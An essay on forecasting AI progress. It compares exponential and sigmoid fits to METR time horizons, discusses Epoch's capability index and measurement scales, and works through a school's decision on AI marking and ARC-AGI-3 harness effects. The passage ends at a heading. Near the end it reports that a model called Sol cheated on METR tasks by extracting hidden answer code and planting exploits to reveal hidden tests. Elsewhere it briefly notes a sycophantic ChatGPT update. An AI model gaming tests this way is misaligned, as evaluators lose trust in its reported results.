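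The three views differ enormously on how much AI will improve. METR measures the length of software task that the best systems complete half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites two doubling times for this length, 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. The table below compares growth at these two rates with a curve that levels off and is now exactly halfway to its ceiling, and with a steady gain of 10% a year.

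| View | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 131 days | 6.9 times today's length | 328 times |
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 times |
| Levelling off, now halfway to the ceiling | less than 2 times | less than 2 times |
| Gain of 10% a year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

People who agree on the faster exponential can still disagree widely about its rate. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies a fivefold to elevenfold gain in a year. In a METR (2026) note, one of the measure's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision.

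A listener who knows only that someone expects AI to improve would not guess that this person doubts language models will lead to AGI, or fears that a different approach will kill everyone. Ruthenis (2025) holds all these views in *A Bear Case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He expected language models to keep progressing, but with steep diminishing returns and less and less connection to models "getting generally smarter". He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that later models would bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps". He expected language models to be very useful tools across the economy in the 2030s, but thought that no known way of improving them would produce AGI. He also thought that someone would find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would die within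 a year of that.

Since Ruthenis expected jumps on benchmarks, higher scores alone can't refute him. His more specific predictions are easier to refute. For example, *A Bear Case* considers whether letting models reason at far greater length might lead to mathematics "being solved". He expected that it wouldn't, but said that if it did, the rest of his predictions might fail. Models have since helped to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That is well short of solving mathematics, but it gives Ruthenis far more reason to doubt his forecast than the news that AI has improved.

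The shape of the curve is in dispute even among people who use the same data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential curve:

time horizon = exp(a + b × release date)

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and it accounts for 98% of the variation between the models. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off:

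time horizon = ceiling × σ(c + d × release date), where σ(x) = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)

Far below its ceiling, a sigmoid is almost the same as an exponential. At x = −4, σ(x) and eˣ differ by less than 2%. At x = 0, the sigmoid is at half its ceiling, and the exponential is twice as high. This is the inflection point, where growth begins to slow. Ge and colleagues' best fit puts it on 6 June 2025. If they were right, the time horizon could never exceed twice the curve's value on that day.

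They also tried a model with two components. One is the quality of the base model, and the other is what the model gains from training in reasoning, which means working through a problem in steps before answering. The components multiply:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues use a model in which each component follows its own sigmoid to explain how progress could look exponential without being so. As one technology flattens out, another takes over, and the product of the components keeps rising steeply until no new technology arrives. In this model, growth in the base models begins to slow on 21 November 2024 and growth in reasoning on 6 June 2026.

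They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's estimates:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid fits best by a wide margin, but the comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They graded every curve on the same models they had used to fit it, and their two-component versions have more adjustable parameters than METR's curve. The table also favours the single sigmoid because it reports squared errors in the time horizon, which that curve was fitted to minimise, whereas METR chose its exponential to keep percentage errors small. Recent models with long horizons dominate the sum of squares.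 Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to it, whereas being wrong by a factor of two about a 4-minute horizon adds at most 16. Ge and colleagues say they are offering a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and accept that exponential growth may well continue.

Later models seem to count against the single sigmoid. METR kept adding models to its plot through Claude Mythos in May 2026, almost a year after the supposed inflection point, and the plot still shows an exponential increase. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons in October and did not challenge this growth. They graded their statistical models on data held back from the fitting, using the Brier score and other rules, which is fairer than grading a curve on the data used to fit it. But they were comparing ways to estimate each AI's horizon, not growth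 curves to draw through the results.

The two-component model is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and METR's plot stops before then. A forecast of the time horizon for June 2026 could have specified an exact measure and amount without helping to decide between the two, because their projections for that month are nearly the same. A forecast for 2028 would distinguish between them.

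### When the direction is news

Some people doubt that AI will improve. Daisy Christodoulou's company, No More Marking, had tried GPT-3 and GPT-4 as essay markers, with underwhelming results. A BBC radio presenter told her that such models should get better with use. In *Will AI just keep getting better?* she writes that she would have agreed completely a year or so earlier, but had become less sure. She points out that air travel got faster for decades and then stopped getting faster, and that progress in antibiotics was rapid and then plateaued. The belief that technology only gets better had begun to feel to her like an article of faith. If she gave improvement a 60% chance at that point, learning that it was coming would have given her 0.74 bits of information, about 25 times as much as it would have given someone who put the chance at 98%.

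An earlier mistake by Christodoulou's company gives the claim's defenders less support. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, she and her team spent a week in early November 2022 reviewing the state of AI, particularly handwriting recognition, and concluded that it was about ten years away from being useful to them. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and within three years AI was helping them a great deal. The team already expected AI to improve but was wrong about how fast, so hearing only that "AI will improve" could not have corrected their mistake.

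People can also accept that AI is improving but forget it when they make plans. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, has a rule for them in his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024): assume that this is the worst AI you will ever use. The rule is too strong as a prediction, because an AI product can get worse, as ChatGPT did when an OpenAI update made it sycophantic. A user whose employer stops paying for the best model may also have to use a worse one for years.

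Mollick's rule is better as planning advice. People who follow it avoid building anything permanent around a flaw that may soon disappear, and they test again later what failed today. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much if the rule is wrong for a week. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Mollick thinks AI will most likely continue to grow either exponentially or linearly. His advice is sensible in both cases, so it can't help anyone who needs to know which to expect.

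The rule does harm when people use it to excuse every flaw in a product on the grounds that the next version will fix it. People can also use it to argue for never buying anything, since next year's AI will always be better. Mollick concludes the opposite and tells people to use AI for everything now, to find out what it is good and bad at.

### A school considers AI marking

A secondary school might want to know whether AI should mark its mock exams. The evidence about today's systems is mixed. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) compared language models with human examiners on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, which are practice papers for the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer independently. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical marks, the examiners agreed with each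 other at 0.65 in English, while the best model agreed with them at 0.75 on average. Agreement was also slightly higher for the best models than between the examiners in maths (0.86 against 0.84) and science (0.74 against 0.69).

These results are encouraging, but all three authors work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's own mock exams. The English result is based on only eight questions. Fox and colleagues also picked the best model in each subject after seeing the scores, which probably makes those models look slightly better than they are.

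OpRaise, a report by Cambridge researchers, was much less favourable about AI marking of university essays. The gap between AI and human marks was largest for the best and the poorest work, and the AI systems gave higher marks to longer essays. According to the University of Cambridge, an essay that a human marked at 75, a solid first, got several points less from every system, and an essay marked at 50 got several points more. A marker that pulls everyone towards the middle can still agree well with examiners on average, but it would frustrate a school that uses mocks to find the pupils who need help.

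#### A ten-year ban

Suppose a school's governors propose to ban AI marking for ten years because of today's errors. They could instead test the latest system once a year, at £500 a test. If a good enough system arrives within five years, the school can use it for at least five more, saving teachers' time worth £6,000 a year. The ban would then cost the school at least £30,000 in lost savings, while ten annual tests cost £5,000. Testing is better than the ban if the chance that a good enough system arrives within five years is more than one in six.

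The governors don't need to know how large the gains will be or in which year they will come, but they need a little more than the direction, since an improvement of 1% in ten years wouldn't make a bad marker usable. Still, someone who accepts that AI marking is getting better will rarely put the chance of a usable system within five years below 17%. A governor who agrees with Carrier might put it lower, and the bare claim, if true and believed, could change that governor's decision.

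England's exam regulator has kept more freedom to change its position than such a ban would allow. Ofqual (2026) says that "for the moment" AI is nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking. But its rules for official qualifications also require human judgement. Forecasts of accuracy are irrelevant to that requirement, because a system that awards marks by AI alone would break the rules even if it never made a mistake.

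#### Buying now or waiting a year

The school's harder choice is when to buy. Systems for mock exams are already on sale. No More Marking's *Double Marker* describes a pilot of one such system with 14 schools in June and July 2026, followed by a round for 50 schools that autumn.

Say that today's system saves the school £3,000 a year after teachers have checked its marks. A system with half as many errors would need much less checking and would save £8,000. If errors fall by only a tenth, teachers have to check nearly as much as before and the saving stays at about £3,000. The school can sign a three-year contract for today's system, or wait a year and use next year's system for the remaining two. Over three years it saves:

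| Choice | Errors halve within a year | Errors fall by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now for three years | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| Wait a year, then buy for two | £16,000 | £6,000 |

These sums are invented, and the real savings could be smaller. Universities and colleges in a British trial found that keeping academics in charge of AI marking might save them no time in the long run (Times Higher Education, *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, 2026).

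With these payoffs, the school should wait if the chance that errors halve is above 30%. If it thinks the chance is 40%, it should wait, because waiting is worth £10,000 on average and buying is worth £9,000. Suppose an adviser knows for certain what will happen. The school would wait in the 40% of cases where the adviser says that errors will halve, and buy in the other 60%, for an average saving of 0.4 × £16,000 + 0.6 × £9,000 = £11,800. That is £1,800 more than the school could expect without the information, so the information is worth £1,800 and the school should pay the adviser no more than that.

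If the adviser is right only 80% of the time in either case, the same calculation gives an average of £10,880, and the advice is still worth £880. An adviser who says only that AI marking will improve is worth nothing to this school, because errors fall in both columns of the table. Although the forecast about Epoch's index carries 2.3 bits of information, it would also be worth nothing here unless the school knew how that index relates to marking errors.

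No More Marking's prediction that costs are more likely to fall a lot than hallucinations are is more specific than the bare claim, but less specific than a forecast. It separates the two improvements the school might hope for, but it has no date and only ranks them by likelihood. If the school is 90% sure that costs will fall sharply, the prediction is consistent with any chance below 90% that errors will halve. If the school assumes that chance is 20%, it should buy now, and it expects to be £1,000 better off than if it had waited, but if it assumes 35%, it should still wait.

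The fall in costs alone may not matter much to the school. Fox and colleagues put the list price of using a model to mark 1,000 papers at between $1 and $120, so even a school paying $120 would hardly notice if the price halved. Its main expense is the teachers' time, which depends on the model's errors. But cheaper models can also reduce errors. No More Marking says in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that lower costs have made more difference to it than better quality in the most advanced models, because it can now have the AI judge each piece of writing several times and weed out inconsistent or biased judgements.

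Repeating a judgement mainly reduces random error. If the errors are independent, the average of nine judgements has a third of the random error of one, but an error that occurs in every judgement stays in the average. No More Marking's AI sometimes tidies up pupils' writing when it transcribes their handwriting, although the company has a system to catch such errors. Judgements based on a tidied transcript will be too generous, however many are averaged. The OpRaise report found that AI systems often agreed more closely with one another than with human markers, which suggests that different systems share some of their errors too. The school needs to know how much of the error is random before it turns a prediction about cost into one about accuracy.

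The school may be able to avoid the problem by asking for a one-year contract. It would save £3,000 in the first year and could then move to next year's system, for a total of £19,000 if errors halve and £9,000 if they barely change. That is at least as good as the other two choices in both cases, so a forecast of accuracy could not change the decision and would be worth nothing. Mollick's advice not to treat today's AI as final would be enough. But if installing a system for a single year costs more than the £3,000 it saves, the one-year contract is worse than waiting, and the school again needs to know how likely errors are to halve by next year.

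## On what scale can AI be said to get better?

A school that hopes its AI will make half as many marking errors can count them to see whether it does. Nobody can check in the same way whether AI in general has become twice as good, or improved faster this year than last. The claims people can truthfully make about improvement depend on the kind of scale they use to measure it.

Finishing positions in a race are an ordinal scale. They show the order of the runners but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, with equal steps, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero is only the freezing point of water. The ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Length is a ratio scale, with equal steps and a true zero, so a 4-metre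 plank is twice as long as a 2-metre plank in any unit.

| Claim | What the scale needs | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be better next year | An order | Finishing positions |
| AI is improving faster than before | Equal steps | Degrees Celsius |
| AI will be twice as good | Equal steps and a true zero | Length |

To say that AI will improve, we only need a way to rank AI systems from worse to better. Arguing about whether progress is exponential or has begun to slow also requires a measure of how much better one system is than another.

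### Percentages on a benchmark

A benchmark percentage measures the share of tasks a model solved on a ratio scale, so a model that solves 60 tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 30. But people usually want the score to represent something broader, such as skill at maths. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calls it absurd to say that a person who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is 50% better at maths than one who gets 4.

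Scores also have a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2, which would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. It adds that the later models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost perfect scores on WinoGrande, a far easier test. The floor can be above zero, since a model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25%. Faulty questions can put the ceiling below 100%.

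Between the floor and the ceiling, the choice of tasks determines the shape of the curve. Suppose that the best model of 2025 can do only the easy tasks in some field, the best model of 2026 can also do the medium ones, and the best model of 2027 can do them all. Two laboratories test the same three models:

| Model | Test with 10 easy, 60 medium and 30 hard tasks | Test with 40 easy, 20 medium and 40 hard tasks |
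|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 40% |
| 2026 | 70% | 60% |
| 2027 | 100% | 100% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gains fall from 60 points to 30 on one and rise from 20 points to 40 on the other. Progress therefore seems to have slowed on the first test and sped up on the second.

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (February 2026), Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, argues that a rise in a benchmark score doesn't show how much a model's ability has improved. Her example is FrontierMath, which at the time had 300 problems apart from an extra-hard set. A jump of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more of them. That could be a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or the model could have picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems, and nobody can tell which from the score. Vaintrob is happy to use such benchmarks to rank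 models roughly, or to track whether a model can do a particular thing yet. She objects when people extend the trend line, or say that a score above 50% puts AI more than halfway to replacing mathematicians.

### Epoch's index

Vaintrob doubts that combining many benchmarks cancels out their quirks. The people who build benchmarks tend to choose similar tasks, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

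Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, at least doesn't just average the percentages. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that some researchers fit to AI progress over time, but here it converts capability rather than time into a test score.

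To get from a score to a capability, we can turn the equation round:

C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

Epoch puts the difficulty of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, at 145.4 and its slope at 0.21. For a model that scores 25%, the logarithm of the odds (0.25/0.75) is −1.10. Dividing by 0.21 gives −5.2, so the model's capability is about 140.2. A model that scores 72% has a capability of about 149.9, which is 9.7 points higher. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same two scores there would imply a gap of more than 25 points.

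Epoch doesn't know the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so it estimates them all together by finding the values that best fit the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The index can still compare two models with no benchmark in common, because other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

The ECI isn't a ratio scale, so percentage differences between its scores are meaningless. In the version that Ho and colleagues published, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, or 66% more. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Converted to that scale, GPT-4's score is about 125, and GPT-5's is only about 20% higher. The percentages differ because the two versions have different zeros, both of which Epoch chose for convenience.

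According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this equality comes from the choice of curve. With the S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts for about as much as going from 88% to 95%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first gain would count for more than three times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried both curves, and Lewis points out that they fit the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the scores can't show which steps are equal.

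Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. He is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, about when developers introduced reasoning models. Around the same time, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. The index may therefore have shifted towards what the new models happened to be good at. He admits that this evidence is far from conclusive, since the slopes would look the same if progress had accelerated and Epoch's method had measured it correctly.

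Human impressions don't match the steps very well either. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-3, but many people were less impressed by the later jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had got used to the models released in between, or that the data on the older models were too sparse. Either could be true, but impressions aren't much use as a check on the scale if researchers can explain away the cases where people weren't impressed.

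### METR's time horizon

Vaintrob has more confidence in measures with natural units. Her examples include METR's time horizon, studies of how much faster people work with AI, the profits AI agents make, and how many steps ahead they can reliably plan. She mentions that she is friends with one of the time horizon's developers. She also trusts scores that belong to an activity, such as Elo ratings in chess, and a few unusually careful collections of tasks, such as GDPval, which she understands to be an attempt at a representative sample of knowledge work.

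METR first measures how long its tasks take people. The current set, described by Nguyen and Fithian, has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at a task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

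METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(human time in minutes)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, a reflects how good the model is, and b is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a is 4.2 and b is 0.7. For a 64-minute task, log₂ 64 is 6 and the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50% and the model's 50% time horizon is 64 minutes. For a 16-minute task, the right-hand side is 1.4 and the chance is 80%, so the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. A company that can check the work and try again might care about the 50% horizon, but one that needs the work to be right most of the time should look at the 80% horizon.

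In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model might have needed five minutes for each. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

If the slope b is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two double at the same pace. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with a shared b predicts unseen results better than METR's original, which estimates b separately for each model. The original can also give odd results. In an example from Lewis, editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The curve has to become steeper to fit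 the extra successes, and the steeper curve falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rises, so the edit makes the model look better on one measure and worse on the other.

Minutes form a ratio scale, so a two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task, but a model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) supports using human time as a common measure for very different kinds of tasks, but points out that some tasks would take people an extremely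 long time and AI very little.

Lewis has a more general objection to treating capability as proportional to the horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained in one update would represent more progress than all AI research up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis thinks is absurd. He concedes that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and that its horizon is very uncertain, but the problem doesn't depend on one model. If the horizon doubles every six months, the gain over the last seven months is always larger than all the gains before it.

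That alone doesn't refute the measure, because anything that grows exponentially has this property. If the money in a savings account doubles every year, the latest year always adds more than all the earlier years together, and the balance is still correct. But every pound in the account has the same value, while nobody has shown that the 700th minute of an AI's time horizon represents as much capability as the 7th.

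### The same progress on two charts

On a chart of the ECI, AI has progressed in a nearly straight line. On a chart of the time horizon in hours, it has shot upwards. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Ho and colleagues had already found a formula that converts one into the other:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is capability on their original scale. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among models they had not used to fit it. They also found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year. If that continued from GPT-5's score of 2.65, the two charts would look like this:

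| Years after GPT-5 | Capability score | Time horizon, as a multiple of GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 58 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 441 |

The same models appear to make steady, modest gains in the middle column and explosive gains in the right-hand column. Citing the straight line as evidence against exponential progress, or the steep curve as evidence for it, therefore requires an argument about which axis is closer to what matters.

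Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder. Someone who knows the times tables answers in a second, while a PhD exam question might take the same person weeks with a textbook. A model that gets steadily better at harder tasks will then have an exponentially growing horizon, even if nothing about the AI is exponential. In METR's data, each 6-percentage-point increase in the score on the whole set of tasks goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon. The time also depends on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code.

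This is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't prove that the straight line is correct. Lewis himself says the numbers are consistent with either the straight line or the steep curve. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful to them. If so, the steep curve would be the better guide to AI's value, even if the straight line were the better guide to its intelligence.

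### What doesn't need equal steps

Commenters on Lewis's post largely accept his argument. One writes that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another points out that even though temperature has a true zero, someone could argue that going from 10 to 100 kelvin is the same change as going from 100 to 1,000. This commenter says scientists manage anyway by listing the outcomes they need and the things they can measure, then building a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements. General capability is too broad to model this way, but a model could predict the chance that an AI completes a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

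Many forecasts of AI progress don't require a scale with equal steps. Stretching or squeezing the axis doesn't change the order of the models on it, so GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on both charts. It also doesn't change when a model passes a given mark. A horizon of 32 hours is the same as five doublings from one hour, so a forecaster who gives a model a 40% chance of reaching it by June should give 40% on either scale. A forecast that an AI will be able to do a named task, such as filling in a particular tax return without mistakes, doesn't require a scale at all.

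Averages are less robust than medians to a change of scale. Suppose a forecaster thinks next year's best horizon is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 64 hours. The median is 8 hours whether she works in hours or in doublings. The average is about 25 hours if she works in hours, but about 13 if she averages the doublings and converts back. She should therefore publish a median and a range.

People can sometimes compare gaps too, even without a proper unit. Lewis's example is democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, someone could reasonably say that AI improved more between GPT-2 and GPT-5 than between two neighbouring versions of Claude. Such judgements work when one gap is much larger than the other, which is usually not the case when people argue about whether AI improved faster this year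 than last year.

A straight line can also predict well even if its units are arbitrary. If the ECI has risen steadily for two years, the simplest forecast is that it will keep doing so, and this can be right even if the points don't all represent the same amount of capability. Vaintrob would prefer that nobody extend trend lines from ordinary benchmarks. That seems too strict for a forecaster who claims only to predict the next reading. But her objection matters more over long periods, because an index made of benchmarks depends on which benchmarks people will build in future.

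Natural units don't make a trend safe to extend, either. Revenue has a true zero and equal steps, and a commenter on Lewis's post agrees with him that it is a pretty good measure. But the commenter also notes that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years, which hardly anyone would take seriously as a forecast.

### When even the order fails

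So far, one model has been better than another and the only question was by how much. Often one model is better at some tasks and worse at others. Vaintrob gives rough figures for FrontierMath, based on how Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to be doing at the time. One model solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the extra-hard ones, while the other solves 60% and 5%. Which is better at maths depends on how much the extra-hard problems count:

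| Weight on the extra-hard problems | Model with 40% and 20% | Model with 60% and 5% | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 46% | The one with 60% and 5% |
| 57% | 29% | 29% | Neither |
| 75% | 25% | 19% | The one with 40% and 20% |

A teacher who wants worked solutions to ordinary problems should give the extra-hard ones almost no weight, while a mathematician stuck on a research problem might care only about those. The weights wouldn't have mattered if one of the models had been ahead on both kinds of problem.

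Any single index has to weight its benchmarks, even if nobody sets the weights by hand. The ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that are more informative about models' general performance. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for maths, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 for maths and 155 overall does as well on maths as a typical model with an overall score of 160. But the domain scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at software, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

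Another approach is to measure several abilities separately. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a system that rates tasks on 18 dimensions and gives each model a profile of its abilities. A profile is more useful than a single number to someone who knows which abilities a job requires. But two models often can't be ranked by their profiles, since one would have to be at least as good on all 18 dimensions.

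Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single capability score explains, on average, 71% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. When two models are years apart, like GPT-4 and GPT-5, almost any sensible way of weighting the benchmarks puts the newer one ahead. The weights matter most when the models are close together, as they usually are when a company announces that it has taken the lead.

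### Predict the reading, then argue for what it means

A precise forecast of AI progress should therefore predict either a score on a named test or success at a named task. Scores also depend on the software around the model and on how the test is scored, so the forecast must specify those too. Whether the test measures what people care about is a separate claim, which needs its own evidence and could be wrong.

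In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to predict that within five years AI will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if their results generalise to real software work. That condition is a separate claim about what the results mean outside the tests. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the answer, whereas someone who spends a month on real software usually has to find out what the customer wants and satisfy colleagues who disagree.

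Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the 50% horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours, by March 2030. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that AI will by then complete half of all real month-long software projects. She should therefore put the chance of both at 30%. If the horizon reaches 167 hours but AI still fails at nearly all real projects of that length, she correctly forecast progress on METR's tasks but misjudged how well they represent real projects.

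Even the prediction about measured time horizons may be hard to settle. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from trend lines. A working month is more than three doublings beyond 16 hours, so METR will probably need much longer tasks before anyone can tell whether the forecaster was right.

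## What must a forecast of AI capability specify?

A forecaster who predicts METR's time horizon for 2030 may find in 2030 that nobody can tell whether she was right. Decision analysts check for this problem beforehand with the clairvoyance test, an idea from Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who helped found decision analysis. They imagine a clairvoyant who can see the whole future, including the result of every test anyone will run, but who can't read the forecaster's mind. A forecast passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it came true without asking what the forecaster meant.

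The sentence "AI will probably get better at long software tasks" fails. Before answering, the clairvoyant would need to know:

- which systems count, and whether they include models that a company keeps to itself
- which tasks the forecaster means, and which version of the test
- the test conditions, such as the tools a model may use, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating
- how much better AI has to get
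- the deadline, and whether the model must be released, tested or written up by then
- who decides, and from what source
- what happens if the people who run the test revise it or abandon it

A complete forecast also needs a numerical probability. The clairvoyant could tell whether the forecast came true without knowing what "probably" meant, but nobody could grade the forecaster without knowing how likely "probably" was.

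### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Suppose someone had forecast that an AI would score at least 90% on it by the end of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9% in another.

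ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for every company's models. A model in this harness can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

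| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The forecast of 90% came true at every effort level in one harness and at none in the other. Effort also matters a lot on the Standard harness, where a forecast of 50% would have come true at high effort and failed at low effort.

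Both scores are valid, because ARC Prize sees the two harnesses as measuring different things: how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A forecaster can use either score but has to choose before the results come out. Comparisons between models also have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many articles, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

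OpenAI had already shown in July how much these conditions matter. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol with its reasoning retained and long conversations compressed. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. Anyone who later forecast "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the settings had reason to know that the score could depend on them.

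### Cheating

METR (2026) caught Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set.

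METR's standard rule counts these attempts as failures, which gives Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. If METR leaves them out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

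Marking a task as a failure when the model cheats can understate the model's ability, because it may have been able to solve the task honestly. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The standard rule is the best default for a forecast, mostly because METR already uses it. If the forecast doesn't specify a rule, the forecaster and a critic can each pick the one that favors their side after seeing the results.

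METR believes the cheating rate also depends on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions. A forecast should therefore adopt METR's whole procedure, not just the name of its test.

### When the test itself changes

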